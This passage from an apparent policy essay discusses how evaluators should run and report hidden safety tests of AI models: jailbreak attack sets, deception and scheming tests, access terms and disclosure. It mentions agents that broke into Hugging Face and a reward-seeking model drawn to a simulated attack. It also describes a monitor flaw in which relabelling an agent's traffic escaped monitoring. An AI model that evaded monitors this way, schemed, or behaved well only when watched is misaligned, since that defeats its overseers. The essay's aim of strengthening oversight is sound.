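The answers are almost the opposite for the earlier test of 1,000 attacks that seek help with computer crime, so staged access suits it well. Engineers need transcripts of successful attacks, and a capable team can invent new attacks fairly quickly. An attack also becomes less dangerous once the developer blocks it, though it might still work on another company's model.

Suppose the evaluator gets the model three weeks before launch. It could spend the first five days running all 1,000 attacks and then give the developer the 400 in the practice set, with transcripts. The developer would have until day 13 to make repairs and choose one candidate. From day 14 to day 18, the evaluator would run the 600 hidden attacks once while a skilled team tried to invent new ones. That leaves three days for surprises, such as the configuration problem that kept AISI from checking the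 final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

One week is too short to carry out this plan well. The evaluator should probably spend the time finding faults, disclose the attacks that worked and retest after the launch, because repairs protect users more than a precise score does. But if the launch depends on passing the test, the developer shouldn't count an unchecked repair toward passing. It should delay the launch or release the model with tighter restrictions.

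### A test of deceptive conduct

A test of whether a model deceives or undermines its developer is harder to plan, because no set of scenarios can support the whole claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) breaks the claim into four parts:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion find no tendency towards it.
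- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Only the second of these is about how the model performs on a test. To assess the others, an evaluator needs training records, logs of internal use and a chance to test the monitors.

The developer can fix the behaviour from a clear description and a few examples. The scenarios aren't dangerous to publish, but realistic ones take a lot of work to write, and training on them may teach the model to recognise the test. The evaluator should keep most of them hidden and, if possible, ask a separate team to write some in a different style.

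Even then, a good result is weak evidence if the model knows that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to the model, including white-box access, to detect test awareness that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the July attack on Hugging Face. Keeping those tests secret would not have helped them detect the misalignment.

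| | Biological capability | Safeguards | Deceptive conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a repair needs | Usually the total score | Transcripts of successful attacks | A description and a few examples |
| Time to write new items | Long | Fairly short | Long |
| Danger from leaked items | High | Moderate until blocked | Low |
| Terms for the developer | Method and total score | Practice set, then a hidden retest | Description and examples; most scenarios hidden |
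| What the evaluator most needs | The model's best performance | Time to retest the final version | Training records and access to the model's internals |

Most items in the biological and deceptive-conduct tests stay hidden because a leaked biology question could help a criminal, while a leaked scenario about deception is more likely to help the model behave well only when someone is watching.

### Equal terms for unequal companies

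For a public ranking, every developer should get the same practice material, the same warning and the same number of attempts on the hidden set. Unlimited attempts for everyone would still favor large companies, which can afford to build more candidates. In the earlier calculation, the best of 20 equally unsafe candidates averaged 8.6%, while a single candidate averaged 10%, so a small company with one candidate would look less safe than it should by comparison. Limiting each developer to two candidates brings the average best score to about 9.6%, which removes most of the advantage.

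A simple rule would let companies pay for practice but not for extra attempts on the hidden set. Practice makes models safer, so there is little reason to stop a company from paying for a lot of it. Extra attempts on the hidden set mostly give the company more chances to score well by luck.

Secrecy can favour large companies too, because they can more easily write their own practice attacks. A free practice set therefore helps small developers most. An elaborate access procedure favours large companies, because they have more lawyers to negotiate the agreement.

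Who chooses the evaluator also matters. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Without such terms, a developer could pick whichever evaluator reveals the most before the final test, and evaluators that kept their test items secret would lose work.

There is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Most developers couldn't match that. A common fund, with contributions that rise with a company's revenue, would let evaluators test small developers' models without charging them, and would make each evaluator less dependent on any one company. The federally funded centres that the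 Federation of American Scientists article recommends don't rely on developers' money, so they avoid that dependence.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how several companies can take part in one exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to releases, which should reduce the pressure of an approaching launch. However, each company still decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

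### When a fault can't wait

An evaluator may find a fault during the hidden test that is so serious it has to tell the developer at once, even though this reveals a hidden item. The two sides should agree in advance on which faults qualify. A reasonable rule would cover any fault that could cause severe harm in a product already on sale or in a model that the company's staff are using. Unreleased models can already be in use, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face while running inside OpenAI. A fault in a model that nobody is using can usually wait a day or two until the test ends, provided the developer doesn't release the model in the meantime.

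Disclosing one family of attacks hardly weakens a large hidden set, but it changes the baseline for the next score. Suppose 30 of the 600 hidden attacks succeed, or 5%, and eight of those 30 come from a family of ten that exposes a severe fault. If the evaluator discloses that family and keeps the other 590 attacks hidden, the same unrepaired model would score 3.7%, because 22 of those 590 succeeded. The evaluator should therefore compare the next candidate with 3.7%, since comparing it with 5% would show an improvement even if the model had not changed.

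The evaluator also needs someone to contact if the developer doesn't respond. Charnock and colleagues recommend naming a senior employee responsible for safety, and taking serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. They propose adding a government body later for particularly serious cases. If the fault probably affects other companies' models, the evaluator should warn them too, so that the tested developer doesn't get a head start on fixing it.

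### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding evaluators in the company changes the choice because they can look for evidence that no set of test items could provide.

METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that none of it was monitored. An outsider sending prompts to the model would have had almost no chance of finding this.

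Embedded evaluators can also study a model long before the final version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present continuously, partly so they can check whether repairs keep working as the company's systems change.

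Access to training data could help protect a hidden test. OpenAI's assessors may get training data and source code, according to the company announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An evaluator with that access could search the data for its own test items. To avoid revealing them, it would have to search using hashes of phrases rather than the phrases themselves, which would catch exact copies but not imitations.

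Charnock and colleagues suggest that early pilots could begin with tests that the evaluator supplies and the developer runs on its own checkpoints. The evaluator would need little access to the model, and the testing need not delay a release. But the developer would have the whole working test and could run it as often as it liked, so the evaluator should treat those items as a practice set and keep others for the final check.

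The current pilots also give evaluators far less access than employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, NPR reported, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable. The non-profit's staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They can also run some of their own tests, but on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

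Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't read about the worst behaviour if it turns up in one of those. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the complete findings, and Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

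Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge, which seems fair. One of the four assessors, the interpretability company Goodfire, will mainly provide findings that OpenAI's own researchers can use to improve safety. Mowshowitz likens this to contract work. It may be very useful, but it is closer to finding faults for the developer than to measuring safety for the public.

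More access creates some problems and leaves others unsolved. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so embedding staff at one large developer may leave nobody to test a smaller one. Embedded evaluators also still have to persuade readers who can't see the evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

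Embedded assessment is probably the best way to examine a model's conduct and a company's internal controls. But it is a poor substitute for hidden attacks in a safeguard test, because an evaluator can read every line of a filter's code and still not know how the filter will perform against a new attack.

### What a published result should state

Readers can learn little from a break rate unless they know what the developer saw and did before the final test. Half a page would be enough to report this for the test of 1,000 attacks.

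| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Items seen | The developer saw 400 of the 1,000 attacks, with transcripts. The other 600 passed through its servers under a no-retention setting. |
| Runs and candidates | The developer ran the practice set on six candidates. The evaluator ran the hidden set twice, on the original model and on the final one. |
| Use in training | The developer trained a filter on the practice transcripts. It says it used no hidden attacks, and the evaluator did not check this. |
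| Fixes made | The developer retrained the filter and began banning accounts after five blocked attacks. |
| Retest | On the hidden attacks, the break rate fell from 10% (60 of 600) to 5% (30 of 600). On the practice attacks, it fell from 10% to 2%. |
| Approval of the text | The developer read a draft and could redact trade secrets. It removed one passage, which did not affect the conclusions. |

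The entry on training is the easiest to leave vague. A report might say "the developer did not train on the test" because the evaluator searched the training data, because the developer signed a promise or because the developer said so when asked in a meeting. The report should state which of these happened. It should also mention any other use the developer made of the test items, such as writing imitations of them or choosing between candidate models.

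METR's recent reviews are good models for the entry on approval. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state at the top that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. They also say that Anthropic redacted nothing, that its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions, and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. These disclosures let readers judge how independent the review was.

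A report can be critical of a developer even when the developer has the right to redact it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted any non-public information in the review, and METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

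Evaluators can use an existing reporting format. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. For chemical and biological tests, evaluators can use STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard listed among the publications of GovAI, a research institute. Whatever the format, the report should list the assumptions behind its main claim, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend for developers. In a safeguard test, the most important assumption is usually that the hidden attacks resemble the ones real attackers will try.

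The report should also identify the exact version the evaluator tested and say what would make the result out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. The 5% result in the example should lapse if the developer replaces the filter or stops banning accounts, or if the hidden attacks leak.
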